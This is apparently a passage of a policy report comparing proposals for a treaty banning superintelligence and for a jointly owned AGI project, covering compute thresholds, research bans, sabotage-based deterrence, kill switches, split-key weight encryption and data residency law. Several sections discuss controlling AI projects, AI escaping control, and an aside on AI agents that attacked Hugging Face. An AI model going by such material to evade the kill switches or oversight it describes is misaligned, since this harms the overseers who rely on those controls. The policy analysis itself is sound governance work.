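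Article V gives states 120 days to finish registering, but the drafters' own timetable takes two years to reach the smallest clusters. It covers clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100.

Small clusters are a less urgent concern because they are slow. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed. A cluster of 16 chips, right at the registration line, then performs 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It needs 10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds, or just under five years, to reach the Strict Threshold, and 18 days to reach the Monitored Threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate two years for the Strict Threshold and 7.3 days for the Monitored Threshold, because they assume 50% use and a less precise number format that about doubles the chip's speed.

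Ten such clusters working together could reach the banned level of training in six months. The agreement therefore forbids owners from splitting a large cluster to avoid registration, and restricts research into training across scattered sites.

On the same assumptions, a registered data centre with 10,000 chips would reach the Strict Threshold in less than three days. Article XI gives a state five days to explain itself when another party accuses it of a breach. Complaints between governments are therefore too slow for large sites, which would need the continuous monitoring that Article VII requires.

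### How a fixed limit erodes

Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, close to the rate that Ho and colleagues cite. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about three, based on the falling prices of open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

Other estimates are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the factor at several times a year and possibly ten or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched older ones with less compute and found a median of about ten, but it describes this method as quite unreliable. The table shows what factors of three and ten would do to the limits if nobody updated them.

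| Years after the limits are set | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run would be worth today, at 3 and 10 times a year | Time for 16 chips to match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model, at 3 and 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,808 days |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴; 10²⁵ | 603 days; 181 days |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴; 10²⁶ | 201 days; 18 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵; 10²⁷ | 67 days; 2 days |

If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a training run just under the Strict Threshold would match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models in a little over four years. At a factor of ten, it would take two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post by the drafters' team, estimates a factor of about 60, which would shorten the time to 13 or 14 months.

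The Technical Body could respond by dividing the thresholds by three every year, but the number of chips that triggers registration would have to fall too. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do the work that needs 16 now, and states would have to start registering individual chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that governments could or should monitor them.

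These calculations may be too pessimistic about small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over ten years may have been only twentyfold, compared with a widely cited general estimate of 22,000-fold. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, the Strict Threshold would be obsolete well before the decades the drafters want had passed.

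### Restricting research

Article VIII is meant to counter erosion by slowing the research that causes it. It restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips and the methods for making them. The Technical Body sorts this research into work that states must monitor and work they must prohibit. No party may fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

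To enforce the restrictions, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. The drafters think this monitoring is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

History gives some reason for doubt. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of employees. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. That treaty had no inspectors, so the AI agreement should do better. But AI research could be harder to detect, because biologists need laboratories, while an idea for training AI more efficiently can fit in a few pages.

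However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the biggest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. If this remains true, the limits on training would also slow prohibited research, and inspectors could concentrate on chips.

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, called verification of the research ban one of the plan's big uncertainties. He added that verification would be much harder once AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors would have to find out what those systems were working on. METR's estimate that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this problem is no longer far off.

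American law might also obstruct the research ban. The First Amendment protects scientific publication, and US courts have never settled whether the government may treat privately developed nuclear ideas as secret from the moment somebody has them. I think the research ban is the weakest part of the agreement, even though the training limits can't last without it.

### Leaving the agreement

A party may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, move its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it faces the same enforcement as any other non-party.

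The clause responds to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear bomb. Small states might comply with it, but the United States and China would probably not hand over their data centres after deciding that their supreme interests required leaving. The drafters mention firmer options, such as switches that let each government permanently shut down the other's clusters. Those would work only as long as neither side found a way to disable them.

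### The version published with the book

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a global halt. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets the same numerical limits but distributes power very differently.

| | The institute's agreement | The version with the book |
|---|---|---|
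| Council | The United States and China at first | 15 states: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones |
| Challenge inspections | Need consensus | Need a majority |
| Other parties | No vote | One vote each in a conference that meets every year |
| Runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Need a report; silence for 30 days counts as approval |
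| Restricted research | Work that materially advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Any improvement to frontier methods, and all research into AI that does not use machine learning |
| Amendments | Need the Council's consensus | Need acceptance by all parties |

The book's version would be better at catching violations by a great power, because a majority could send inspectors to Texas or Shanghai over the host's objection. For the same reason, the United States and China would be less likely to sign it.

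### Enforcement against states outside

Both versions would deny outsiders AI chips and the machines for making them. Scher and colleagues see this as an incentive to join, since members could keep using chips under supervision. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could impose economic sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. Trade law might limit some of these measures (see the discussion of the World Trade Organization).

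Article XII allows a party to take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and must normally come after milder measures have failed. The party must publicly announce what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the target country's government.

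Article XII lets a state act without any other state's prior agreement. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself. The article also covers action against members, so on paper it would let China bomb an American data centre.

A credible threat of force would improve deterrence, because a strike raises the penalty for cheating and, if it comes before training ends, also removes the gain.

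### The legal objection and the risk of war

The UN Charter prohibits force against another state, with two main exceptions: the Security Council can authorise it, and a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also defend itself when an attack is imminent. But training a model is not an armed attack, and a developer that hopes to sell the model is not planning one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future threat, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

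A new treaty could not easily change this. Its parties could promise not to retaliate against one another, but the treaty would not bind states that had not joined it. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter duties would also override its duties under the treaty.

Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state, and that it could develop so fast that states must defend themselves before it exists. Some lawyers would partly support this argument, because they consider a threat imminent when a state has reached its last feasible chance to stop it. With superintelligence, that chance may come before training ends. But these lawyers still require an attack that somebody is about to launch, so the drafters also need to extend self-defence to accidents.

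Their other, practical answer is that states already attack programmes they fear, as the United States and Israel did in Iran, and that written conditions might restrain them. The drafters also believe deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. These are reasonable arguments for having conditions, but past strikes do not show that such force is legal. The attacks on Iran also ended the inspections of its enriched uranium.

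Security Council authorisation is a sounder legal route to using force. If the United States and China had both signed the agreement, the main obstacle would be a veto by Russia, France or Britain. Article XII treats an appeal to the Council as one of the steps before force, but lets a state act without the Council's approval.

Escalation worries me more than legality. Russia, India and several other countries that might stay outside the treaty have nuclear weapons, and might respond to a strike on a data centre as they would to any other attack. The draft treaty relies on narrow targets and a public promise to stop, but the country under attack may not believe that promise. The evidence used to justify a strike may also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist, and a building full of ordinary servers is easy to mistake for a secret AI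 project. Even a well-aimed strike would destroy only the chips, while copies of the weights might already be elsewhere.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) names only export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as ways to deter outsiders. These measures would be easier to defend in law and much less likely to start a war, but they may fail against a determined government, as sanctions failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

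### Whether safe uses would survive

The draft treaty is meant to let people keep using existing AI services. Chips in registered buildings could run old models, and companies could still build specialised tools. But if the Technical Body couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Many verification methods are still prototypes, so some harmless services might have to stop until engineers improved the methods.

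The longer governments wait, the harder it becomes to let people keep running existing models. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that the models of the time were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warned that once a dangerous model existed, an agreement would have to control its use as well as new training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 and the evidence that AI is accelerating research at Anthropic make that judgement doubtful. A ban signed in 2027 would probably have to prohibit running some models that companies already have.

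### Who decides that the ban may end

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the ban, including years of success in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, expert agreement that the methods work, and a globally monitored development project. The draft makes none of these conditions binding. The Council can change the agreement by consensus, so the United States and China could end the ban together at any time, and either could prolong it indefinitely.

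The book's amendment rule would let a single small state keep the ban in force. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a third arrangement, in which an international agency would set the limits and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. This arrangement gives expertise priority over politics, but the agency would be judging its own ability.

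A better rule might require approval from the frontier states, a large majority of the other parties and an independent scientific panel. It would give countries that bear the risk a say in ending the ban, without letting any small state block the decision alone. Negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as proof of safety, which researchers have not yet done.

### The case against a ban

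Some opponents think that the benefits of AI are too large to postpone. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Whether a delay would save lives overall depends on how long it lasts and how much risk it removes. As a rough calculation, suppose that superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, an expected loss of 800 million lives, and that a delay would remove the whole risk. Suppose also that superintelligence could otherwise prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. A delay of up to about 13 years would then save more lives than it lost. With a 1% risk, the limit would be 16 months.

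Both assumptions are extreme. No technology is likely to end all deaths at once, which favours a longer delay. The delay should be shorter, however, if a ban would not remove the whole risk, and it may not. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whose existence depends on avoiding extinction. Scher and colleagues simply consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments act against much smaller dangers, such as those from nuclear power.

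The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the treaty's premise. They regard AI as a normal technology that will spread gradually and remain under human control. They argue that restricting access would concentrate power and make society more fragile, and that governments should work on resilience instead. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper to launch than to defend against. The two sides disagree mostly about how capable AI will become and how fast, and recent progress has strengthened the drafters' case on speed.

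Other critics fear the power a ban would give governments to control large computers and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think that without a ban, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be worse. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it, and Scher and colleagues doubt that they can.

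Some people who take the danger seriously would prefer a short pause in which AI systems do most of the safety research. The drafters object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. The next part covers another alternative, building advanced AI jointly.

### Whether states would join

Scher and colleagues concede that the United States and China were not worried enough in mid-2025 to accept their agreement. In September 2026 the White House still saw no reason to pause. Under the draft, the United States would also give up its technological lead, and China would have to open its data centres to American inspectors. Russia, India and the European states would have to accept limits on their developers without having a vote on the Council.

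The campaign for a ban has grown nonetheless. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, counts the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon among the ban's supporters. Miotti also reports that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned about superintelligence and called for binding limits. These supporters come from across the political spectrum, but few hold executive power in Washington, and Miotti names no Chinese officials among them.

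MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then share warnings and announce large training runs in advance. Limits would follow after the two countries had tested ways to verify them. This path is more politically plausible, but it takes time, and the number of chips to register keeps rising. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

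### How long a treaty takes

Earlier weapons treaties took much longer than AI forecasts allow. In the table, the time for the Non-Proliferation Treaty starts with the first American draft, and the time for the chemical weapons treaty starts with the creation of a formal working group. The last column applies the same pace to talks that open in January 2027.

| Treaty | Talks begin | Opens for signature | In force | Total | In force at the same pace |
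|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months | August 2031 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years 1 month | February 2044 |

Even the earlier of these dates is later than Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030, and Lifland and colleagues think superintelligence could arrive before 2028. If forecasters who expect slower progress are right, the nuclear treaty's pace might be fast enough, but the chemical treaty's would still be risky.

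A draft would shorten the talks but not ratification, which took 20 months for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and more than four years for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Agreements among a few powers can be much quicker. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text of a partial nuclear test ban in less than two weeks, and it entered into force that October. But they had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they left out underground tests, which were hard to detect.

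The United States and China could take a similar shortcut for AI by freezing the largest training runs, which need the data centres that are easiest to spot. They could announce the freeze before completing the chip register or agreeing on research restrictions. It would not restrain smaller projects or other countries, but it is the only part of the draft that I can imagine taking effect in 2027.

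## Proposals for a jointly owned international AI project

Some researchers think that if states decide to build the most capable AI rather than freeze or ban its development, they should build it together in one jointly owned project and stop their own companies from competing with it. The partners could then slow down at dangerous moments without worrying that a competitor would overtake them.

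The idea dates from 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs before controls were in place, the Americans insisted on working controls first, and the plan failed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI monopoly would meet some of the same obstacles. The order in which countries act would probably be one of them, because the leading country's partners would have to stop their own programmes before they knew whether it would share.

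### Forethought's plan

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed proposal for a jointly owned project, including a plain-English draft treaty. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can, whatever their level of expertise. The project would build AGI first and superintelligence later.

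Under Forethought's plan, nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other governments and large companies could buy shares later. China could join this way, but Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. The plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

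Members would need the project's approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside it, and inspectors would have to be able to verify that the model could not automate much AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty. The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner because it wants the project to have a lead long enough to pause for months at critical points. This is risky because the larger runs would come first and the pause would depend on a later vote.

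Members would share profits in proportion to their investment. Non-members that respected the training limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". Together they would get 10% of the shares, half divided equally between countries and half by population. They would also get cheap access to approved models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. All other countries would lose AI-related trade. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion in a year and every country qualified, the 10% would be worth about $12 for each person in the world. The American share of 52%, which the United States would have paid for, would be worth about $1,500 per American.

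### Why not one country, private firms or the UN?

Forethought compares the joint project with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantages of the joint project | Disadvantages of the joint project |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the United States alone | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; may have a larger lead | More bureaucracy; harder to keep secrets |
| Private firms under regulation | More likely to end the race; governments could improve security | Concentrates power; may reduce innovation |
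| A project led by the UN | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

The United States would need a reason to share control of a project it could attempt alone. Forethought suggests that allies could contribute money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. The largest training run may cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or to build a rival project, as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

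The author prefers the joint project only tentatively, and calls the specifics "almost certainly off-base". The author's main worries are that this kind of government would be very unusual, that bureaucracy would lead to bad decisions, and that power would become too concentrated. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, the author reports having become more hesitant since first writing it. The author now thinks it more likely that AI will accelerate its own software progress fairly modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI reliably follow people's intentions. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly.

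### Who can decide and who can block

Under weighted voting, a member's votes depend on its share of the project. Suppose a decision needs a share *q* of the votes and the largest member holds a share *w*. That member can pass the decision alone if *w* is at least *q*, and can block it alone if the others' combined share, 1 − *w*, is less than *q*.

| Largest member's share | Ordinary decisions (more than half) | Major decisions (two-thirds) |
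|---|---|---|
| 52% | Decides alone | Can block alone, but needs 14.7 more points to win |
| 40% | Can neither decide nor block alone | Can block alone, but needs 26.7 more points to win |
| 30% | Can neither decide nor block alone | Can neither decide nor block alone |

Small members can have less power than their shares suggest. If four members hold 52%, 20%, 16% and 12%, the largest can win major decisions with the support of either the second or the third. Support from the fourth alone brings it to 64%, which is not enough, and the three smaller members have only 48% together. The fourth member's vote therefore never changes the result, despite its 12% share.

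In Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52%, the other eight founders would have 15% between them, and later investors could buy 23%. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision.

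This second requirement, the founders' agreement, matters because companies can buy shares but get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the 10% for countries in good standing also carried no votes, the founders would hold all the votes. The United States would then have 52 of every 67 votes, or 78%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. Yet the plan's draft treaty leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement. If the treaty instead measured two-thirds against all shares, including non-voting ones, the United States and all eight allies together would have 67%, barely enough to pass. Negotiators would have to decide which shares to count before they could work out how much power each member had.

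### Intelsat and CERN

Forethought takes much of this design from Intelsat, a consortium set up by agreements in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that the United States had the technology and money to build the system alone, but it wanted to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. The agreements came two years after the American law that authorised them, and the satellites covered every continent by 1969.

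Each country's votes were proportional to its investment share, which negotiators based on estimates of its international telephone traffic. The United States started with about 60%. Its share fell as new members joined, but newcomers together could never hold more than 17%, so the American share stayed above half. Important decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra votes required fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so with their support the United States could then overrule the Europeans on those matters.

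Permanent agreements replaced these temporary terms in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%, which moved the United States from the first row of the table to the second. The American company that had managed the satellites also lost that role. The United States had expected its technological lead to shrink and had accepted less influence later in return for speed and control at the start.

An AI project might not follow the same path. Forethought's draft also calls for new terms no later than five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. But superintelligence might give the United States the power to ignore its partners, which satellites never did. Forethought recognises that if American dominance grew over time, the United States would be less willing to make such a trade. If the other members have lost their bargaining power by the time the talks begin, the promise to renegotiate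 will do little to protect them.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a looser model. Each member state has one vote in the CERN Council, and the founding convention requires CERN to publish its results and avoid military work. CERN has no authority over other laboratories, so nobody needs its permission to build a particle accelerator. It can end cooperation with a country, as it did with Russia in 2024, but it cannot stop that country's research.

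A "CERN for AI" that published its results openly could do safety research well, because even rivals benefit when such results spread. During the Cold War, for example, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Publishing a method for building superintelligence would be much more dangerous. A laboratory with no power over its competitors also could not end a race to build it.

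### Keeping one member from taking over

The voting rules protect the allies only if the United States cannot seize the project. Forethought would put half of the data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding state could use. The project would also encrypt the weights so that unlocking them required six of the nine founders.

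One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the secret key is the number 7, and any two members should be able to recover it. The project chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each member a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two members can work out the line from their points and find the key, but one member alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any number. To require six members, the project would use a polynomial of degree five, which takes six points to determine.

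Splitting the key protects the weights in storage but not while the model is running. The chips need access to the weights to run the model, and half of those chips would be on American soil, so the project would also need hardware that resists tampering by the country hosting it.

Forethought suspects that the United States would reject the kill switches. It also mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States seized its half and the allies destroyed theirs, it would still have half the computing power. It could make up the loss in under eight months if algorithms improved threefold a year, or in under four if they improved tenfold. The milder switches would therefore delay a takeover but not prevent it.

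### Deterrence by sabotage

Kill switches build on a broader idea about deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to dominating them or escaping control. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would first spy, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, with missile strikes among the last steps. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default, and that states could make it safer with inspections, remote data centres and joint off-switches.

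The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an attacker that would gain *V* by disarming its rival and has a probability π of succeeding. The attacker loses *I* by attacking and, if the attack fails, a further *D* to retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With a 10% chance of success, a *D* of 100 and an *I* of 10, *V* would have to be more than 1,000. But the paper argues that a country that has lost the race to AGI has no credible way to retaliate, because the winner would dominate it in every field. Sabotage therefore has to happen before the winner reaches AGI.

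To act in time, everyone must know when a project has gone too far. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while AI progress is harder to judge. For instance, METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up was so uncertain that nobody could have told whether the company had crossed a red line set at a twofold speed-up. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also concludes that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clear line and a believable commitment to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer such critics by arguing that threatened states would probably turn to sabotage anyway. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone.

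### Multi-sovereign deterrence

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign deterrence" would build deterrence into a joint project. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute at a few secure sites and develop AI there for its members. It could cut off a member that broke the rules. To counter the organisation itself, or a state that tried to seize it, roughly 30% of the members could together switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack the sites, which would be far from cities.

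An example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose one member tries to seize the project, and each of ten others independently has a 50% chance of noticing and using its switch in time. Suppose also that each has a 5% chance of mistakenly wanting a shutdown in a year when nothing is wrong.

| Members needed for a shutdown | Chance of stopping a real seizure | Chance that enough members err in the same year |
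|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 99.9% | 40% |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 1.2% |
| 6 of 10 | 38% | Less than 0.001% |

Three of ten looks like a good compromise, but real governments would not be independent. Allies share intelligence, so they could all miss the same warning or all panic at the same false one.

Members must also be willing to use the switch. This makes sense when the chance that a suspected seizure is real, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the harm from a shutdown. If a seizure would do five times as much harm as a shutdown, a government should act once it thinks a seizure is more than 20% likely. A temporary shutdown is a more credible threat than destroying the chips because a mistake would do less harm.

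The switch has to work against a host that has had time to prepare. If the chips stop only when they receive a signal, the host can keep them running by unplugging a cable. Chips that stop unless their licence is renewed would be more reliable, but they are still only a proposal.

Missile strikes are the least credible part of the scheme. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, though either might take the risk if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. It is even harder to imagine the Netherlands or New Zealand bombing a data centre in Texas, so the credibility of most members' threats depends on the switch.

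*Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects deterrence to be temporary even when the threat is credible, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a rival can build. It also warns that states under a deterrence regime would want AI that strongly favoured their own side, which could make dangerous behaviour more likely. But it notes that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of escalation too.

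### Too much power in one place

Critics can fairly say that a joint project would create what a would-be dictator needs. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the first project to build it might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then in effect be a world government, even if its founding treaty did not call it one.

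Forethought argues that a company or a single country could gain the same power as a joint project, with fewer checks. This argument is strong if someone is going to build superintelligence soon anyway, but much weaker if governments could enforce a ban. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies because each would resist domination by the others. It also wants fixed voting shares, since a country that could create large numbers of digital citizens might otherwise outvote the rest.

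Choosing democracies as members is also only partly reassuring. Forethought cites a survey in which 31% of people in the countries most likely to join thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 64% across 24 countries. But a bad government in Washington would still control 52% of the project, whatever people in the other countries thought.

### A single target for thieves

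Combining the best researchers, chips and weights in one project would make it a target for foreign intelligence services. If each of the nine founders kept a complete copy of the weights and had an independent 2% chance of having it stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 17% a year. If the weights were instead encrypted and the key split among the founders, a thief would need to steal key shares from six founders or break into a running data centre.

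Defenders of a joint project can reply that competing companies also give thieves several targets, and that governments could impose stricter security on a single project. They are probably right about outside hackers. Insiders are harder to stop, because a joint project needs staff from many countries and each government has its own reasons to want a private copy of the AI. If a theft succeeded, the project would also lose the lead that was supposed to give it time to be careful.

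### Countries left outside

A joint project between the United States and its allies could make China race harder. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would not wait while the United States built superintelligence alone, and China might see little difference between that and a project in which the United States holds 52% of the votes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that China is racing towards superintelligence yet. If that is right, the project could start the race it was meant to prevent.

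Forethought hopes that profits, access to models and promises about sovereignty would persuade outsiders to stay calm. China could also buy shares, but even if it bought all 23% on offer, the other shareholders could outvote it on major decisions. In return, it would have to give up independent frontier training. Few great powers would accept those terms, and they would have good reason to doubt a promise that a superintelligent project could later break with few consequences.

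A separate agreement with China might work better than giving it a minority stake. The joint project and China could accept the same training limits and inspect each other, which would preserve some balance between them. But the project would then give up its monopoly, which Forethought considers one of the project's main benefits.

### Who tells the agent what to do

If a superintelligent agent obeys its instructions, whoever controls those instructions controls the project. Forethought counts setting the basic constraints on them as a major decision, and suggests that the constraints forbid loyalty to any one country or person. A two-thirds majority would also decide when to deploy a model.

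Most choices after deployment would be ordinary ones, such as whether the agent should work first on vaccines or drones, or whose request it should handle when two conflict. The United States could settle these alone unless the treaty listed them as major. The draft does not specify who decides whether a question is major, so the first serious dispute might be about that. An independent court could rule on it, but probably too slowly to affect what the agent did.

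Negotiators could instead build the limits into the agent, so that it refused certain orders even from a majority. It might refuse, for instance, to help one member disarm another or to remove the kill switches. This would protect small members better than votes they were bound to lose. But nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent agent follow such rules reliably.

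## Data residency rules

A government with little say in how an agent is built might still want to control the copies that its own hospitals and ministries use, and could require those copies to run on its territory. Many governments already have similar rules for data, called data residency rules, which legally require certain data to be stored or processed within a territory. Lawmakers usually want to protect privacy, keep information from foreign spies, or make sure that their own police can access it.

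### Copies, bans and conditions

The mildest rule requires companies to keep a copy of their data inside the country. Indian companies, for example, may keep their accounts on servers abroad, but they must also keep a backup in India and update it every day. The data can still leave the country, and an Indian inspector can read it even if the foreign host refuses to help.

A ban on exporting data is much stricter. Australia bars the operators of its national health record system from holding patients' records outside the country, with narrow exceptions. In 2018 India's central bank ordered payment companies to store their data only in India. In 2021 it stopped Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers for 11 months because the company had not complied.

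Other rules let data leave on conditions. The European Union and China mostly take this approach, while the United States combines conditions with bans.

### The European Union

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may send personal data to a country whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate. For other countries, it usually signs a contract with standard clauses in which the recipient promises to follow European standards. Regulators can fine violators up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data was safe there.

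The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems has twice successfully challenged the arrangement for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. The European Court of Justice annulled the Commission's adequacy decisions in 2015 and 2020 because American surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). The 2020 judgment left standard contractual clauses in place, but companies must now check whether the recipient's government would let the recipient comply with them.

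A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, has been in force since 2023, and more than 3,700 organisations use it. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, lost a case against it in September 2025 and has appealed. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss, without cause, members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the framework. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by Schrems's organisation noyb, counts 259 places where the EU's decision approving the framework relies on the commission's independence. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that American and European officials see no threat to it. But the EU's data protection board has asked for a review, and Schrems is preparing another challenge. Standard clauses do not depend on the framework.

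This history shows a risk of licensing foreign hosts for AI agents. A court in one country can remove the legal basis for hosting in another, and a hospital that relies on an agent hosted there would then need a replacement quickly.

### China

China requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" within the country, and regulates data exports by size and sensitivity. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) set the export thresholds, which are based on the number of people whose data a company has exported since 1 January of the current year.

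| Export | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | No special procedure |
| Ordinary information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract or a certificate |
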